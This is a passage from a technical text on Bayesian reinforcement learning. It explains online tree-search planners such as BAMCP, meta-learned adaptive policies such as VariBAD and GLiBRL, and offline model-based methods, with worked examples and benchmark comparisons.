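An agent only needs to choose an action for the hyperstate it is in. In *online planning*, it searches the futures it can reach from there, takes the action that looks best, observes the result, updates its belief and searches again. BEETLE instead computes a policy before the task begins, using a sample of beliefs that may come up. *Bayesian Sparse Sampling for On-line Reward Optimization* (Wang, Lizotte and colleagues, 2005) calls this approach pre-compilation and points out that the policy may be inaccurate at the beliefs the agent actually reaches. Online planning avoids that problem but needs computation before every action, so pre-compilation may be the only option when decisions have to be instant.

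### Sampling a tree of futures

The simplest search builds a tree with a branch for every action and, below each action, a branch for every next state. The planner then works back from the ends of the tree, averaging over next states and taking the maximum over actions, as in the earlier three-step example. For a robot that knows nothing about its grid of 100 cells and four moves, each step multiplies the number of branches by up to 400, so five steps can produce up to about $10^{13}$ branches.

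*Sparse sampling*, which Kearns, Mansour and Ng developed for ordinary MDPs, draws a fixed number of next states for each action instead of listing them all. With five draws per action, the search tree for the grid has 20 branches after one step and 3.2 million after five, and would be no larger for a grid of a million cells. The number of branches still grows exponentially with depth, reaching $10^{13}$ after ten steps. The method is guaranteed to be near-optimal, but only with sample sizes and depths that Wang and colleagues consider computationally impractical for any real problem.

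In a Bayes-adaptive MDP, every sampled outcome also requires its own belief update, because the probabilities of the next outcome depend on the updated belief. With Dirichlet counts, these updates take almost no time. But if the prior is complicated enough to require Markov chain Monte Carlo and each update takes a tenth of a second, the 3.2 million updates needed to choose one action take nearly four days.

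Wang and colleagues reduced the computation by growing the tree unevenly. At each decision in the tree, their planner samples a model from the belief at that point and follows the best action under that model. It adds branches until the tree reaches a fixed number of nodes. Posterior sampling only guides the search, and the agent chooses its real action using the values backed up through the tree.

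This planner and ordinary sparse sampling both beat the simpler rules on a five-armed bandit with trees the size of a full search one or two steps deep, and they performed about equally well. This planner's uneven tree had a clear advantage when the actions formed a continuous range and similar actions had similar rewards.

But in the earlier problem with ten doors and a lever that reveals the right one, posterior sampling never chose the lever, so this tree never grows a branch below it. Wang and colleagues' planner values an unexplored action at its average reward times the number of steps left. That value is zero for the lever, so the agent never pulls it.

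### One model per simulation

*Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search*, by Guez, Silver and Dayan, introduced Bayes-Adaptive Monte-Carlo Planning, or BAMCP, in 2012. It also builds a tree of possible histories, but it updates the belief only after real observations. Before each real action, it repeats the following simulation until time runs out:

1. Draw one complete model of the dynamics from the current belief.
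2. Starting from the current state, choose actions with the UCT formula below and draw each next state from that model.
3. On reaching a history that is not yet in the tree, add it, then finish the episode with a simple default policy, still using the same model. This last part is called a *rollout*.
4. For every action taken inside the tree, add the return that followed it to that action's running average.

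The agent then takes the action with the highest average at the root, which is the current hyperstate.

UCT stands for "upper confidence bounds applied to trees". At history $h$, it chooses the action that maximises

$$Q(h,a)+c\,\sqrt{\frac{\log N(h)}{N(h,a)}},$$

where $Q(h,a)$ is the average return so far, $N(h)$ and $N(h,a)$ are the numbers of visits to the history and tries of the action, and $c$ is a constant. Suppose simulations have passed through a history 100 times. They took one action 90 times, with an average return of 5, and another 10 times, with an average of 4. With $c=3$ the scores are 5.68 and 6.04, so the next simulation takes the second action despite its lower average. This bonus only directs the search. Unlike the bonuses in the previous section, it adds nothing to the value of an action.

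UCT tries every action at least once, including the lever. At first the lever looks slightly worse than a door, because with random rollouts it returns about 1.7 over the 20 steps and a door returns about 1.8. As the tree grows below each reading of the lever, more simulations open the door that reading indicates, and the lever's average rises towards 19.

### Why the tree needs no belief updates

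BAMCP's first step, known as *root sampling*, comes from an earlier planner for POMDPs. The simulations are correct as a group, even though a simulation that "observes" several slips keeps using the model it drew before them.

Suppose the robot's floor is dry, wet or icy, with slip probabilities of 0.05, 0.2 and 0.5, and 3,000 simulations draw each kind of floor 1,000 times. On the first move, about 50 of the dry simulations slip, along with 200 of the wet ones and 500 of the icy ones. These 750 simulations share the history "slipped once", and two thirds of them have an icy floor, which matches the posterior probability of ice after one slip. On the next move, about 293 of the 750 slip again, or 39%, which matches the averaged transition probability under the updated belief.

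The same thing happens at every history. The number of simulations that arrive with a particular model is proportional to the model's probability at the root times the probability of the observed transitions under that model, which is Bayes' rule. Guez, Heess and colleagues, in *Bayes-Adaptive Simulation-based Search with Value Function Approximation*, give a short proof that also covers continuous states. For a fixed sequence of actions, the probability of a sequence of states is

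$$\prod_t\int P_\theta(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\,b_t(\theta)\,d\theta=\int\prod_t P_\theta(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\;b_0(\theta)\,d\theta .$$

The left side updates the belief $b_t$ at every step, and the right side draws a model once from the root belief $b_0$. Sam's chance of two harmless parties, which came out the same both ways earlier, is a simple example.

The argument holds only if the choice of action depends on the history and the results of earlier simulations, and not on the model drawn for the current simulation. If each simulation took the best action under its own model, it would always open the paying door. Every door would then look certain to pay, although each has only a one in ten chance of paying.

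With 10,000 simulations of 50 steps each, root sampling needs one belief update and 10,000 draws, while updating the belief at every step inside the tree could need half a million updates. As the number of simulations grows, BAMCP's value at the root converges to the Bayes-optimal value, up to a small error from cutting simulations off at a finite depth. The convergence theorem requires a suitable $c$, such as one above $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, which is 20 for rewards of up to 1 and $\gamma=0.95$. Guez, Silver and Dayan used $c=3$ in their benchmark and got similar results with 0.5, 1 and 5.

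### Cheaper draws and better rollouts

Drawing even one complete model can take a lot of computation. A maze with 264 states and four moves has 1,056 rows of transition probabilities, but a simulation of 50 steps uses at most 50 of them. *Lazy sampling* draws a row only when a simulation first uses it. If the prior links the rows, the planner draws the shared unknowns first and then each row given what it has already drawn. The planner has to keep each row until the simulation ends, because if it drew a new one on every visit, nothing would carry over from one visit to the next. In the maze, lazy sampling made planning 35 times faster.

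The rollouts matter most when simulations are few or when reward requires a long, exact sequence of actions, because random rollouts then almost never find it. BAMCP therefore learns a rollout policy from the agent's real experience with Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from observed transitions without building a model. A rollout takes the action with the highest estimate half the time and a random action otherwise. The estimates direct simulations towards places where the agent has found reward before, with almost no extra computation, and the random actions keep the simulations from only repeating what has already worked.

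### The 2012 benchmark

*Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* benchmarked BAMCP against three other Bayesian methods: BFS3, SBOSS, and Kolter and Ng's exploration bonus. BFS3 is a form of sparse sampling that keeps upper and lower bounds on each node's value. SBOSS refines BOSS, the optimistic method that combines several sampled models.

The double loop is the earlier Loop test. On the two grids, the only reward is in the corner opposite the start, and moves sometimes fail. In Dearden's maze, the agent collects up to three flags and earns a reward for each one it brings to the goal. Scores are total rewards. Every method had the same limit on planning time.

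| | Double loop | 5×5 grid | 10×10 grid | Dearden's maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps in the task | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Planning limit per step | 0.25 s | 1 s | 1 s | 1.5 s |
| BAMCP | 387.6 | 72.9 | 32.7 | 965 |
| SBOSS | 371.5 | 59.3 | 21.8 | 671 |
| BFS3 | 382.2 | 66 | 10.4 | 241 |
| Exploration bonus | 386 | 67.5 | 10 | 185 |

On the double loop, BAMCP leads the exploration bonus by 1.6, barely more than its margin of error of 1.5. Its lead in the maze is much clearer, despite wide margins of error (±73 for BAMCP and ±126 for SBOSS).

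BFS3 does badly in the maze because the agent gets no reward until it has taken many correct steps. Until the tree covers every path of that length, the upper bounds stay too high for BFS3 to distinguish good branches from bad ones, even if one simulation happens to solve the maze. In BAMCP, a single successful simulation immediately raises the averages along its path, and later simulations tend to follow that path. More planning time helped BAMCP, but the bonus method could not use it, and SBOSS became too optimistic as it combined more samples.

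BAMCP did less well in a later comparison by Grover, Basu and Dimitrakakis (2020), *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via Deep, Sparse Sampling*. They tuned every method on ten runs and then tested it on 100 new ones. Their own method scored 945 to BAMCP's 738 in the maze, and 50.9 to 37.1 on the 10×10 grid. On the double loop, BAMCP scored 309 and came last.

The two sets of BAMCP results aren't directly comparable. The 2012 runs used about as many simulations as the time limit allowed, while the later study, after tuning, used 100 per step for the double loop and 1,000 for the maze. Its reported running times work out at about 0.001 and 0.09 seconds per step, far below the limits. More time might not have closed the gap, though. Grover and colleagues found that BAMCP's performance fell when they raised the number of simulations from 100,000 to a million, and they don't explain why.

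Deeper, sparser sampling looks further ahead than ordinary sparse sampling by branching on whole policies instead of single actions. It draws a few models from the belief, solves each one, and follows each resulting policy for $K$ steps before branching again. With two policies, two simulations of each and $K=10$, looking 20 steps ahead takes on the order of $4^2=16$ branches. Ordinary sparse sampling with four actions and two draws would need $8^{20}$, or about $10^{18}$.

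Grover and colleagues prove a bound on the loss compared with the Bayes-optimal policy, under assumptions about how quickly the belief settles. But for $\gamma=0.95$ and $K=10$, one term of the bound is already 24, which exceeds the largest possible return of 20.

The best setting for the maze was four policies, each followed for 100 steps, with no further branching. The plan therefore contained no later decision that could depend on what the agent learned, so the score of 945 is not evidence that planning to gain information helps in the maze. Since every policy is optimal for some sampled model, this method would never pull the lever either.

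### Priors that counts cannot represent

Root sampling helps most when belief updates require a lot of computation. Guez, Silver and Dayan demonstrated this on an infinite grid in which each column $i$ has an unknown number $p_i$ and each row $j$ an unknown $q_j$. A cell contains a reward of 1 with probability $p_iq_j$, and visiting the cell uses up the reward. With a Beta(1,2) prior for columns and Beta(2,1) for rows, the chance of a reward in an unexplored cell is 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9. Finding one reward raises that chance to 1/3 for other cells in the same column and to 1/4 for other cells in the same row.

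An empty cell is harder to learn from because its probability, $1-p_iq_j$, doesn't split into a separate factor for each unknown. The agent therefore can't record the result by adding one to a count, and has to approximate the belief by Markov chain Monte Carlo. Sparse sampling would have to do this at every node of its tree, whereas BAMCP does it only at the root. Rules that solve a sampled or averaged model cannot handle the grid directly, because it has infinitely many states. BAMCP collected more reward as its planning time increased, and less when its prior was wrong.

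The inference at the root can still be a bottleneck. Markov chain Monte Carlo samples from the posterior only after enough steps, and the agent needs new samples after every real observation. If the chain hasn't run long enough, every simulation starts from a distorted belief, and searching longer does not correct the error.

*Better Optimism By Bayes* (Guez, Silver and Dayan, 2014) tests BAMCP on real data that its prior does not describe exactly. The agent sees mushrooms one at a time from a dataset of 8,124 and decides whether to eat each one based on its 22 attributes. Eating an edible mushroom gives a reward of 5, eating a poisonous one gives −15, and ignoring a mushroom gives 0. About 52% are edible, so eating a random mushroom gives an average reward of −4.6. The prior assumes that mushrooms come in an unknown number of types, each with its own typical attributes and chance of being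 poisonous.

BAMCP achieved a positive return over 150 steps, in which the agent could eat at most 75 mushrooms, even when it started with no examples. Posterior sampling with the same prior earned a lower return, including when both agents began with 15 labelled mushrooms.

A simulated version of the task suggests why. Each case offers three unfamiliar options, and each option is equally likely to be worth 5, 2, 0, −1 or −10. The average is −0.8, so skipping every case is best if nothing learned from one applies to the next. But in 78% of models drawn from the belief, at least one option has a positive reward, and an agent using posterior sampling then tries it. BAMCP took more risks and skipped fewer cases when the cases had a lot in common. It needed 60,000 simulations per decision.

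### Good plans behind poor-looking branches

BAMCP's convergence theorem gives no bound on how many simulations are needed, and the number can be enormous. *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (Coquelin and Munos, 2014, dating from 2007) contains an example in which an agent has $D$ chances to stop or continue. With $D=4$, stopping at once earns 0.75. Stopping after one, two or three continuations earns 0.5, 0.25 or 0, and continuing all four times earns 1.

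Until a simulation has continued four times in a row, every simulation that continues at all does worse than stopping at once. UCT therefore almost always stops at the first choice. Its bonus makes it continue occasionally, but the same problem recurs in those few simulations at the second and third choices. The formula treats the average return below a branch as a fair estimate of the branch's value, but that average reflects the poor choices the search is still making further down.

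Orseau and Munos (2024), in *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, corrected an oversight in the original proof and calculated that, for $D=25$, a variant of UCT with a more exploratory bonus needs at least $2^{1024}$ simulations before it first finds the reward of 1. Trying every sequence of choices would take $2^{25}$, or about 34 million. The lower bound for ordinary UCT, which BAMCP uses, grows even faster with depth. AlphaZero's search rule, used in DeepMind's program for chess and Go, has the same weakness as the variant if its neural network rates both choices equally.

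The example is extreme, and a planner that exploited the problem's determinism could avoid it by never revisiting an ending. But the same pattern can occur in Bayesian planning whenever an agent must take several steps that sacrifice reward to reach useful information. If the lever stood at the end of a long corridor, the agent would give up a chance to open a door with each step towards it, and only simulations that reached the lever would show any benefit.

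A larger bonus can prevent this. Coquelin and Munos multiply it by a factor that grows exponentially with the remaining depth, and they prove a bound on the regret relative to the best path through the tree. With that bonus, however, the search divides its time almost equally between two branches for a very long time, even when all the rewards are 1 in one branch and 0 in the other. One can also argue for dropping the bandit formula, because UCT is designed to collect reward during the simulated search, while the agent benefits only from the quality of its final choice.

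*Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning* (Dam, Panaganti and colleagues, 2026) gives a finite-time guarantee for a robust version of tree search that handles uncertain dynamics and rewards. After $n$ simulations, the error in the value at the root shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. This doesn't supply the finite-time guarantee that BAMCP lacks, because robust planning guards against unfavourable models instead of averaging over a belief.

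### Sharing values between histories

A search tree estimates the value of every history from scratch, even when two histories contain the same transitions in a different order and so lead to the same belief. Guez, Silver and Dayan merged histories with equal transition counts, but this helped only marginally because UCT tends to concentrate on one of several equivalent paths anyway. Merging also doesn't help when beliefs are similar but not identical, and with continuous measurements hardly any two histories match exactly.

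Guez, Heess and colleagues replaced the tree with a formula that estimates the value of any history. Their planner draws a fixed set of models, 50 in one experiment, and gives them equal weights at the root. After each simulated transition, it multiplies each model's weight by the probability that model gave to the transition. The formula takes the weights and the physical state as inputs, and the planner adjusts the formula's coefficients after each simulation. Histories that lead to the same belief get the same weights, and similar beliefs get similar weights, so one simulation can improve the estimates for many histories it never visited.

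They tested the planner on a pendulum that has to swing back and forth before it can balance upright. In the ordinary version, the new planner and BAMCP both balanced the pendulum within 8.5 seconds in most runs, and simpler rules did not do much worse. In a harder version, balancing was equally likely to be rewarded or penalized, and the agent could find out which by visiting certain positions. The new planner then balanced the pendulum within 20 seconds in more than 80% of runs, compared with about 35% for BAMCP. Posterior sampling and a version of the new planner that did not model changes in the agent's belief almost never succeeded.

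*Bayes Adaptive Monte Carlo Tree Search for Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Le and colleagues, 2024) keeps the tree and adapts it to continuous states and actions. The planner limits the number of next states below each action and adds new ones as visits accumulate. Between additions, it sends simulations to the existing next state with the fewest visits.

This breaks root sampling. If the planner sends simulations to "slipped" to even out the visits, regardless of which floor they have drawn, the share of arrivals with an icy floor will no longer be two thirds. Chen and colleagues therefore update the belief inside the tree. This is practical because their belief is only one weight for each of a few neural-network models, learned from a fixed set of recorded data. They also subtract a penalty from the reward wherever the models disagree, in case all of them are wrong there.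 They prove that the planner converges to the optimal value of this penalised problem, apart from an error due to limited search depth, though the convergence rate contains unspecified constants. The method beat earlier ones on twelve simulated robot tasks and three tasks of controlling plasma in a fusion reactor.

### Goals that depend on the past

Some goals can't be expressed as a reward for the current state and action. "Visit A, then B, then C", for example, depends on which places the agent has already visited. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Hau and Abate, 2026) extends BAMCP to goals written in linear temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until".

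The method first translates the goal into an *automaton*, a small machine whose state records how much of the task the agent has completed. Each node of the search tree contains the physical state, the belief and the automaton's state. When the task can no longer succeed in a simulation, for example because the agent has entered a forbidden area, the planner ends the simulation with a value of zero. The agent also gets a small reward for each new stage of the task it reaches, because otherwise it might never complete a long sequence by chance and would have nothing to learn from.

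On a slippery 10×10 grid, the Bayesian agent learned to visit three places in order with a 99.8% success rate after 75 training episodes. A model-free method needed 125 episodes to reach 99.5%. On a task that required visiting two places repeatedly, the Bayesian agent completed 4.54 rounds on average, compared with 3.94 for the model-free method. Both methods achieved perfect scores at balancing a pole on a cart, and the Bayesian agent again needed fewer episodes.

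With the same number of training episodes, ordinary BAMCP succeeded at the three-place task only 7.8% of the time and completed 0.08 rounds of the repeated task. This is mainly evidence that the agent needs a memory of its progress, because ordinary BAMCP cannot tell during its search which places it has already visited. Rewards for intermediate stages mattered about as much. Without them, success on the three-place task was 5.7% after 75 episodes, and training took 175 episodes to converge.

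Hau and Abate also added a safety check that uses the learned model. If the chosen action is too likely to lead straight into a forbidden area, the agent takes the second-best action instead. Over 40 training episodes, this reduced the average number of violations from 21.5 to 18.7, about 13%. The spread across runs was about 2.6 both with and without the check, so the true effect could be smaller. The check made no difference in the first ten episodes, when the agent had the least data on which moves were dangerous.

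## Training a network to adapt before it is deployed

BAMCP has to search again before every action. If the agent will face many environments from the same prior, the designer can do most of this computation once, before deployment. The designer samples simulated environments from the prior and trains a neural network with memory to collect as much reward as possible in them. After deployment, the network's weights stay fixed, and it adapts to a new environment only through changes in its memory. Researchers call this approach *meta-learning* and refer to each sampled environment as a *task*.

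### Why the best such policy is Bayes-optimal

Let $J_\theta(\pi)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ in an environment with dynamics $\theta$. The policy chooses each action from the whole history so far. Training looks for the policy with the highest average return over tasks drawn from the prior $b_0$:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb E_{\theta\sim b_0}\big[J_\theta(\pi)\big].$$

For a fixed $\theta$, the probability of a history is the product of the policy's action probabilities and the transition probabilities under $\theta$. The policy never receives $\theta$, so its action probabilities for a given history are the same in every task, and averaging over the prior changes only the product of the transition probabilities. By the identity behind root sampling, that average equals the product of the transition probabilities averaged under a belief updated at every step, which are the transition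 probabilities of the Bayes-adaptive MDP (BAMDP). Every policy therefore has the same average return in training as in the BAMDP, and the same policy is best in both.

In the three-step choice between a safe 0.55 and a risky action, the trainer would draw $p$ from the flat prior, run the network for three steps, record the return and repeat. Over many draws, the average return of choosing the risky action until it first fails approaches the 1.725 we found with the Bellman equation. No step computes a belief, and the network only needs enough memory to act differently after histories that require different actions, which here means remembering whether the risky action has failed yet.

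Training the network takes a lot of experience. Returns under this policy have a standard deviation of 0.78, and they exceed those from always choosing the safe option by 0.075 on average, so about 440 simulated tasks are needed for that advantage to exceed two standard errors.

The argument concerns the best policy, which training may not find. It also assumes that the memory can hold everything relevant in the history and that the training tasks follow the prior. De Vries, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *VariBASed* that if a task lasts several episodes, the memory must carry over between episodes and reset only when the task changes.

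### Recurrent training without an explicit belief

The simplest version is RL², from 2016. At each step, a recurrent network receives the current state and the previous action and reward, and it carries a list of numbers (its hidden state) forward to the next step. Ordinary reinforcement learning then adjusts the weights to raise the total return. Hoppmann and Scholz (2026), in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, treat RL² as the first landmark of memory-based meta-learning and contrast it with gradient-based methods such as MAML, which learns starting weights that a few further training steps can adapt to a new task. Gradient-based methods usually collect data first and exploit it after the update, so they miss reward that an agent with memory could have earned within its first episode.

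An RL² agent's hidden state may encode a belief, but only if the network could learn what to remember from reward alone. The agent has no separate component that can be read as a belief.

### VariBAD

*VariBAD* (Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues, 2019) trains the belief separately. It describes each task by a short vector $m$, which has five entries in the experiments, and trains three networks.

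1. The *encoder*, a recurrent network, reads the states, actions and rewards so far, $\tau_{:t}$, and outputs the mean and spread of a normal distribution $q(m\mid\tau_{:t})$. This is the approximate belief.
2. The *decoder* predicts rewards and next states from a state, an action and a value of $m$.
3. The *policy* reads the current state together with the mean and spread, and chooses an action.

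At each step $t$, the encoder and decoder try to maximise

$$\mathbb E_{q(m\mid\tau_{:t})}\big[\log p(\tau_{:H^+}\mid m)\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(m\mid\tau_{:t})\,\big\|\,q(m\mid\tau_{:t-1})\big).$$

The first term rewards accurate predictions of the entire run, which ends at $H^+$, including steps the encoder has not processed yet. The second subtracts the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new belief is from the previous one. The belief therefore moves only when that improves the predictions enough to outweigh this penalty.

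Training the encoder to predict the future makes it represent uncertainty. If a goal is equally likely to be in any of ten unvisited cells, the prediction loss is lowest when the decoder gives each cell a probability of 1/10. An encoder trained only to reproduce the past could store the visited cells and represent nothing about the others.

The policy learns from reward in the usual way. Zintgraf and colleagues found that they did not need to pass the policy's learning signal back into the encoder, and that training was considerably faster when they left it out. They discard the decoder after training. Removing the decoder and its loss from training as well would leave essentially RL².

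In one test, an agent had to find a hidden goal on a 5×5 grid, with a reward of 1 for each step on the goal and a penalty of 0.1 for each step elsewhere. It had four episodes of 15 steps, and the goal stayed in the same place throughout. The exact Bayes-optimal policy searched the possible cells systematically and, from the second episode on, performed as well as an agent that knew where the goal was. An agent using posterior sampling walked straight to one guessed cell after another, revisited cells on the way, and needed six episodes to reach that level. VariBAD reached it from the third episode.

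VariBAD found exactly the Bayes-optimal policy in 4 of 20 training runs, and RL² in none. Both came very close in the other runs, usually falling short because the cells they left unsearched did not all lie on one short path for the second episode. A more practical difference appeared when testing continued past the four episodes used in training. RL²'s return fell, probably because its 128-number hidden state drifted, while VariBAD's belief stayed settled.

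The locomotion tests used simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The robots had to run forwards or backwards, run at a target speed, or walk with randomised physical properties. Only VariBAD and RL² adapted within the first episode of 200 steps, and both came close to a policy that was given the task as input. RL² did worse than VariBAD on one of the direction tasks and learned more slowly. PEARL, a method that resembles posterior sampling, performed well only from the third episode. When the task was to run left, it could spend the first two episodes running right.

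These tests require less exploration than they appear to. A robot that must find out whether to run forwards or backwards can tell from its first few rewards, whichever way it sets off, and VariBAD's belief settled within a few steps. In all of these experiments, the decoder predicted only rewards, even for the walker whose dynamics varied, because that gave better results. The experiments are therefore good evidence that a trained network can adapt fast, but weaker evidence that it can hold an accurate belief about unknown dynamics.

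### Adding a planner to the learned belief

VariBASed, published in February 2026, uses its learned belief and model to plan before each action, whereas VariBAD acts without looking ahead. The planner starts several imagined futures, called particles, from the current hyperstate. At each imagined step, it draws an action from the policy, draws a reward and next state from the model, and updates the belief with the encoder. It then gives more weight to particles with high reward and high estimated value, and resamples, which duplicates promising particles and drops poor ones. The first actions of the surviving particles guide the agent, and the policy network learns to imitate them.

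The learned belief is only approximate, so at each step the planner also draws several tasks from it and reweights them by how likely the latest imagined transition is under each task. This applies Bayes' rule for one step, treating the encoder's previous belief as correct.

Planning is used during training because it takes little computation compared with learning. Training on a long history requires computing gradients through the whole sequence, whereas planning with a few more particles adds only a little work per action. If planning produces better examples to learn from, the network may need fewer updates.

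De Vries and colleagues tested this on two small problems, with 30 training runs each. On a grid with a hidden goal and six episodes of ten steps, the results clearly improved when the agent went from planning one step ahead with 8 particles to planning four steps ahead with 32. They raised both numbers together, so we can't tell which mattered. On the other problem, finding the best input to an unknown function in 20 tries, more particles made the agent slightly worse, and performance levelled off early and then declined with further training. De Vries and colleagues suspect that the noise from having few particles kept the agent exploring.

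The only baseline for VariBASed was an RL² agent that did not learn at all, which the paper says may be due to poor tuning. Zintgraf and colleagues had earlier trained RL² nearly to the Bayes-optimal level on a similar grid. The experiments therefore show that deeper planning can help VariBASed, but not that VariBASed beats a well-trained network without a planner.

### Exact updates with linear task models

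GLiBRL, the method in *Meta-RL with Bayesian Linear Task Models* (You and Kurniawati, 2025), removes the approximate encoder. Neural networks learn features of states and actions that all tasks share, so tasks differ only in the weights that turn those features into predicted rewards and next states. With a suitable prior over the weights and the noise, Bayes' rule has an exact solution, much as it does for Dirichlet counts.

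With a single feature, the update is easy to follow. Suppose the expected reward is $w$ times the feature, and the prior on $w$ has mean 0 and the weight of one observation. The agent sees a reward of 2 when the feature is 1. The mean of $w$ rises to $2/2=1$, and the belief now has the weight of two observations. After a second identical result the mean is $4/3$ and the weight is three. In general, with a row of features for each observation stacked in a matrix $C$ and the outcomes in $Y$, the updates are

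$$\Xi'=\Xi+C^\top C,\qquad M'=\Xi'^{-1}\big(C^\top Y+\Xi M\big),$$

where $M$ holds the means and $\Xi$ plays the part of the counts. The order of the observations makes no difference. That lets GLiBRL learn from shuffled old data, which recurrent encoders handle badly.

The first formula contains no outcomes, so if the noise level were fixed, the belief would become more certain with every observation, however badly the model predicted it. GLiBRL avoids this by also inferring the noise level, so that large errors widen the belief. In You and Kurniawati's experiments, inferring the noise level substantially reduced errors in predicting the next state.

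The policy, however, receives only the means. In the example, nine observations with an average reward of 1.11 also give a mean of 1, but with five times the weight of the belief after one observation. The policy gets the same input in both cases, even though there is little left to learn after nine observations but not after one. The weight of the belief is also what separated Beta(1,1) from Beta(500,500) for Sam, and a policy without it can't in general be Bayes-optimal. You and Kurniawati tried giving the policy the spread as well as the means and found that this made training very unstable.

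On three MuJoCo tasks, GLiBRL matched or beat RL², VariBAD and another memory-based method after one million training steps, compared with ten million for each of those methods. Part of that advantage comes from GLiBRL's more data-efficient learning algorithm, which the others could not easily use. PEARL is a fairer comparison because it used the same algorithm and the same number of steps. GLiBRL's return was up to 1.8 times PEARL's.

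Meta-World, a set of robot-arm tasks, is harder because the agent trains on 10 or 45 tasks and then faces five it has never practised. GLiBRL had the highest overall success rate in both versions. It did not lead on every task, and with 10 training tasks MAML had a slightly better average rank (2.25 against 2.50, where 1 is best). With 45, GLiBRL had the best average rank, at 2.32 against MAML's 2.48.

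### Larger collections of tasks

An agent that is Bayes-optimal on ten training tasks is not guaranteed to be so on an eleventh. One response is to train on a far wider range of tasks, in the hope that a new task will resemble some mixture of old ones. Hoppmann and Scholz trace a line of increasingly complex memory-based learners from RL² to DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, which they treat as representative of large generalist agents. They single out two techniques for training at that scale. *Distillation* trains a new network to imitate an earlier one, so the new network doesn't have to start from scratch. An *automated curriculum* keeps choosing tasks that suit the agent's current ability.

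A curriculum helps training but changes the prior. Suppose the curriculum for the three-step choice drew $p$ only between 0.5 and 1. Even after two losses the average of $p$ would be 0.625, so the best policy for these tasks would always choose the risky action. Under the original flat prior that policy earns 1.5, less than the 1.65 from never trying the risky action. To get the Bayes-optimal policy for the original prior, the designer has to return to that prior before training ends or correct for the difference. Hoppmann and Scholz also use separate tasks for training, monitoring progress and the final test, since a network may score well on the training tasks only because it has memorised them.

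### Learning from a fixed dataset

Sometimes there is no simulator to draw tasks from, only a record of what happened under another controller, and the agent can't try anything before deployment. Researchers call this *offline* reinforcement learning. The agent starts with a belief about the dynamics that the data have already narrowed in situations the earlier controller encountered and left wide elsewhere. Researchers usually represent this belief, again, with a set of neural-network models, which disagree most in unfamiliar situations.

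Lin, Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief*, give more weight to pessimistic models. For each state and action, their method, PhyB, draws ten models from a larger pool and computes the value of the outcome each one predicts. It keeps the five lowest values $q_i$ and averages them with weights proportional to $e^{-q_i/\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is 0.33 by default. If the ten values run from 9.0 to 10.8 in steps of 0.2, the plain average is 9.9, the worst case is 9.0, and PhyB uses 9.19.

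Lin and colleagues call the result a posterior belief, but the weights depend on how bad an outcome each model predicts for the agent, whereas Bayes' rule would use how well the model explains the data. Their policy also has no memory. It is closer to the robust planning described earlier than to a Bayes-optimal policy, although it considers several models instead of only the worst. The guarantee that its value estimates are pessimistic requires the true dynamics to be among the sampled models, and a set of learned networks can only approximate this condition.

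On 18 standard datasets from simulated robots, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100, PhyB averaged 91.0, against 88.2 for the next best method, and scored highest on 12. On a currency-selling task with a random exchange rate, it scored 101.6, but a much simpler method scored 100.4, a difference well within the spread between runs. Replacing the weighted average with a single pessimistic model lowered the scores, in one case from 85.4 to 67.1.

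More pessimism did not always improve scores. On the three datasets that mix medium and expert data, drawing only five models and keeping all of them gave higher scores than the default, with one robot's score rising from 112.4 to 118.0.

Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, take the opposite approach. They treat the learned models as draws from the belief and train an agent with memory across them, so that it can learn after deployment what the data didn't show. In their example, a slot machine has two arms, and the dataset contains only pulls of the first, which pays half the time. An agent penalized heavily enough for uncertainty always pulls the first arm. An agent trained on the belief tries the second arm and then commits to the better one. If it needs ten tries, then over 100 steps it earns 3 units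 of reward less than it would by always pulling the first arm when the second pays 20% of the time, and 30 more when the second pays 80%.

The agent can now be misled by rewards that exist only in a model's errors. Imagined runs normally stop after a few steps and add an estimate of all later value, which tends to be too high where there are no data. Ni and colleagues used longer runs because discounting shrinks this estimate. With $\gamma=0.99$, it is reduced to 95% of its original size after 5 steps, 53% after 64 and 0.6% after 512. Model errors accumulate over long runs, so their method, NEUBAY, ends a run when the models disagree too much. It typically planned 64 to 512 steps ahead. Across 33 datasets, it performed about as well as the leading pessimistic methods, and it achieved the best result yet on seven. It did best where the recorded behaviour was poor, as the two-armed example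 suggests.

Whether pessimism makes sense depends on what happens after deployment. It does if a single bad trial is unacceptable or the agent will act only briefly. Otherwise, removing options in advance may hurt performance. Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that an action with almost no probability after offline training is hard to recover later, because further training often only reweights what the policy already does.

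### How trained agents fail

**Tasks outside the training distribution.** Suppose the designer trains Sam's policy on tasks in which the chance $p$ of staying healthy after a party is always between 0.7 and 0.9. Partying when healthy is right in all of them, so the policy never has a reason to stop. Even an exact Bayesian with this prior would keep partying if $p$ were actually 0.3. Zintgraf and colleagues add that a network's encoder may update wrongly on data unlike any in training, and its policy may choose poor actions given the resulting belief. A sign that the task is outside the training distribution is that outcomes keep occurring that have a low probability under the agent's model. For example, seven or more illnesses in ten parties would have at most about a 1% chance in any of the training tasks. The designer could check for this by continuing to run VariBAD's decoder, which is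 otherwise discarded after training.

Training can also miss a useful way to explore. In the example with ten doors and a lever that reveals the right one, a network soon learns to try the doors one at a time and stay with the one that gives a reward, for a return of 15.5. If it then pulls the lever first but doesn't yet use the reading, its return falls to 14.5, so training discourages pulling the lever. The return rises to 19 only when the network both pulls the lever and opens the door it indicates. A flat learning curve doesn't show whether training has found the best policy or is stuck at 15.5. Neither does a gap to the informed optimum of 20, since even the Bayes-optimal policy falls short of that. A better sign that training is stuck is that repeated runs end at different returns, or that a simple hand-written policy beats the network.

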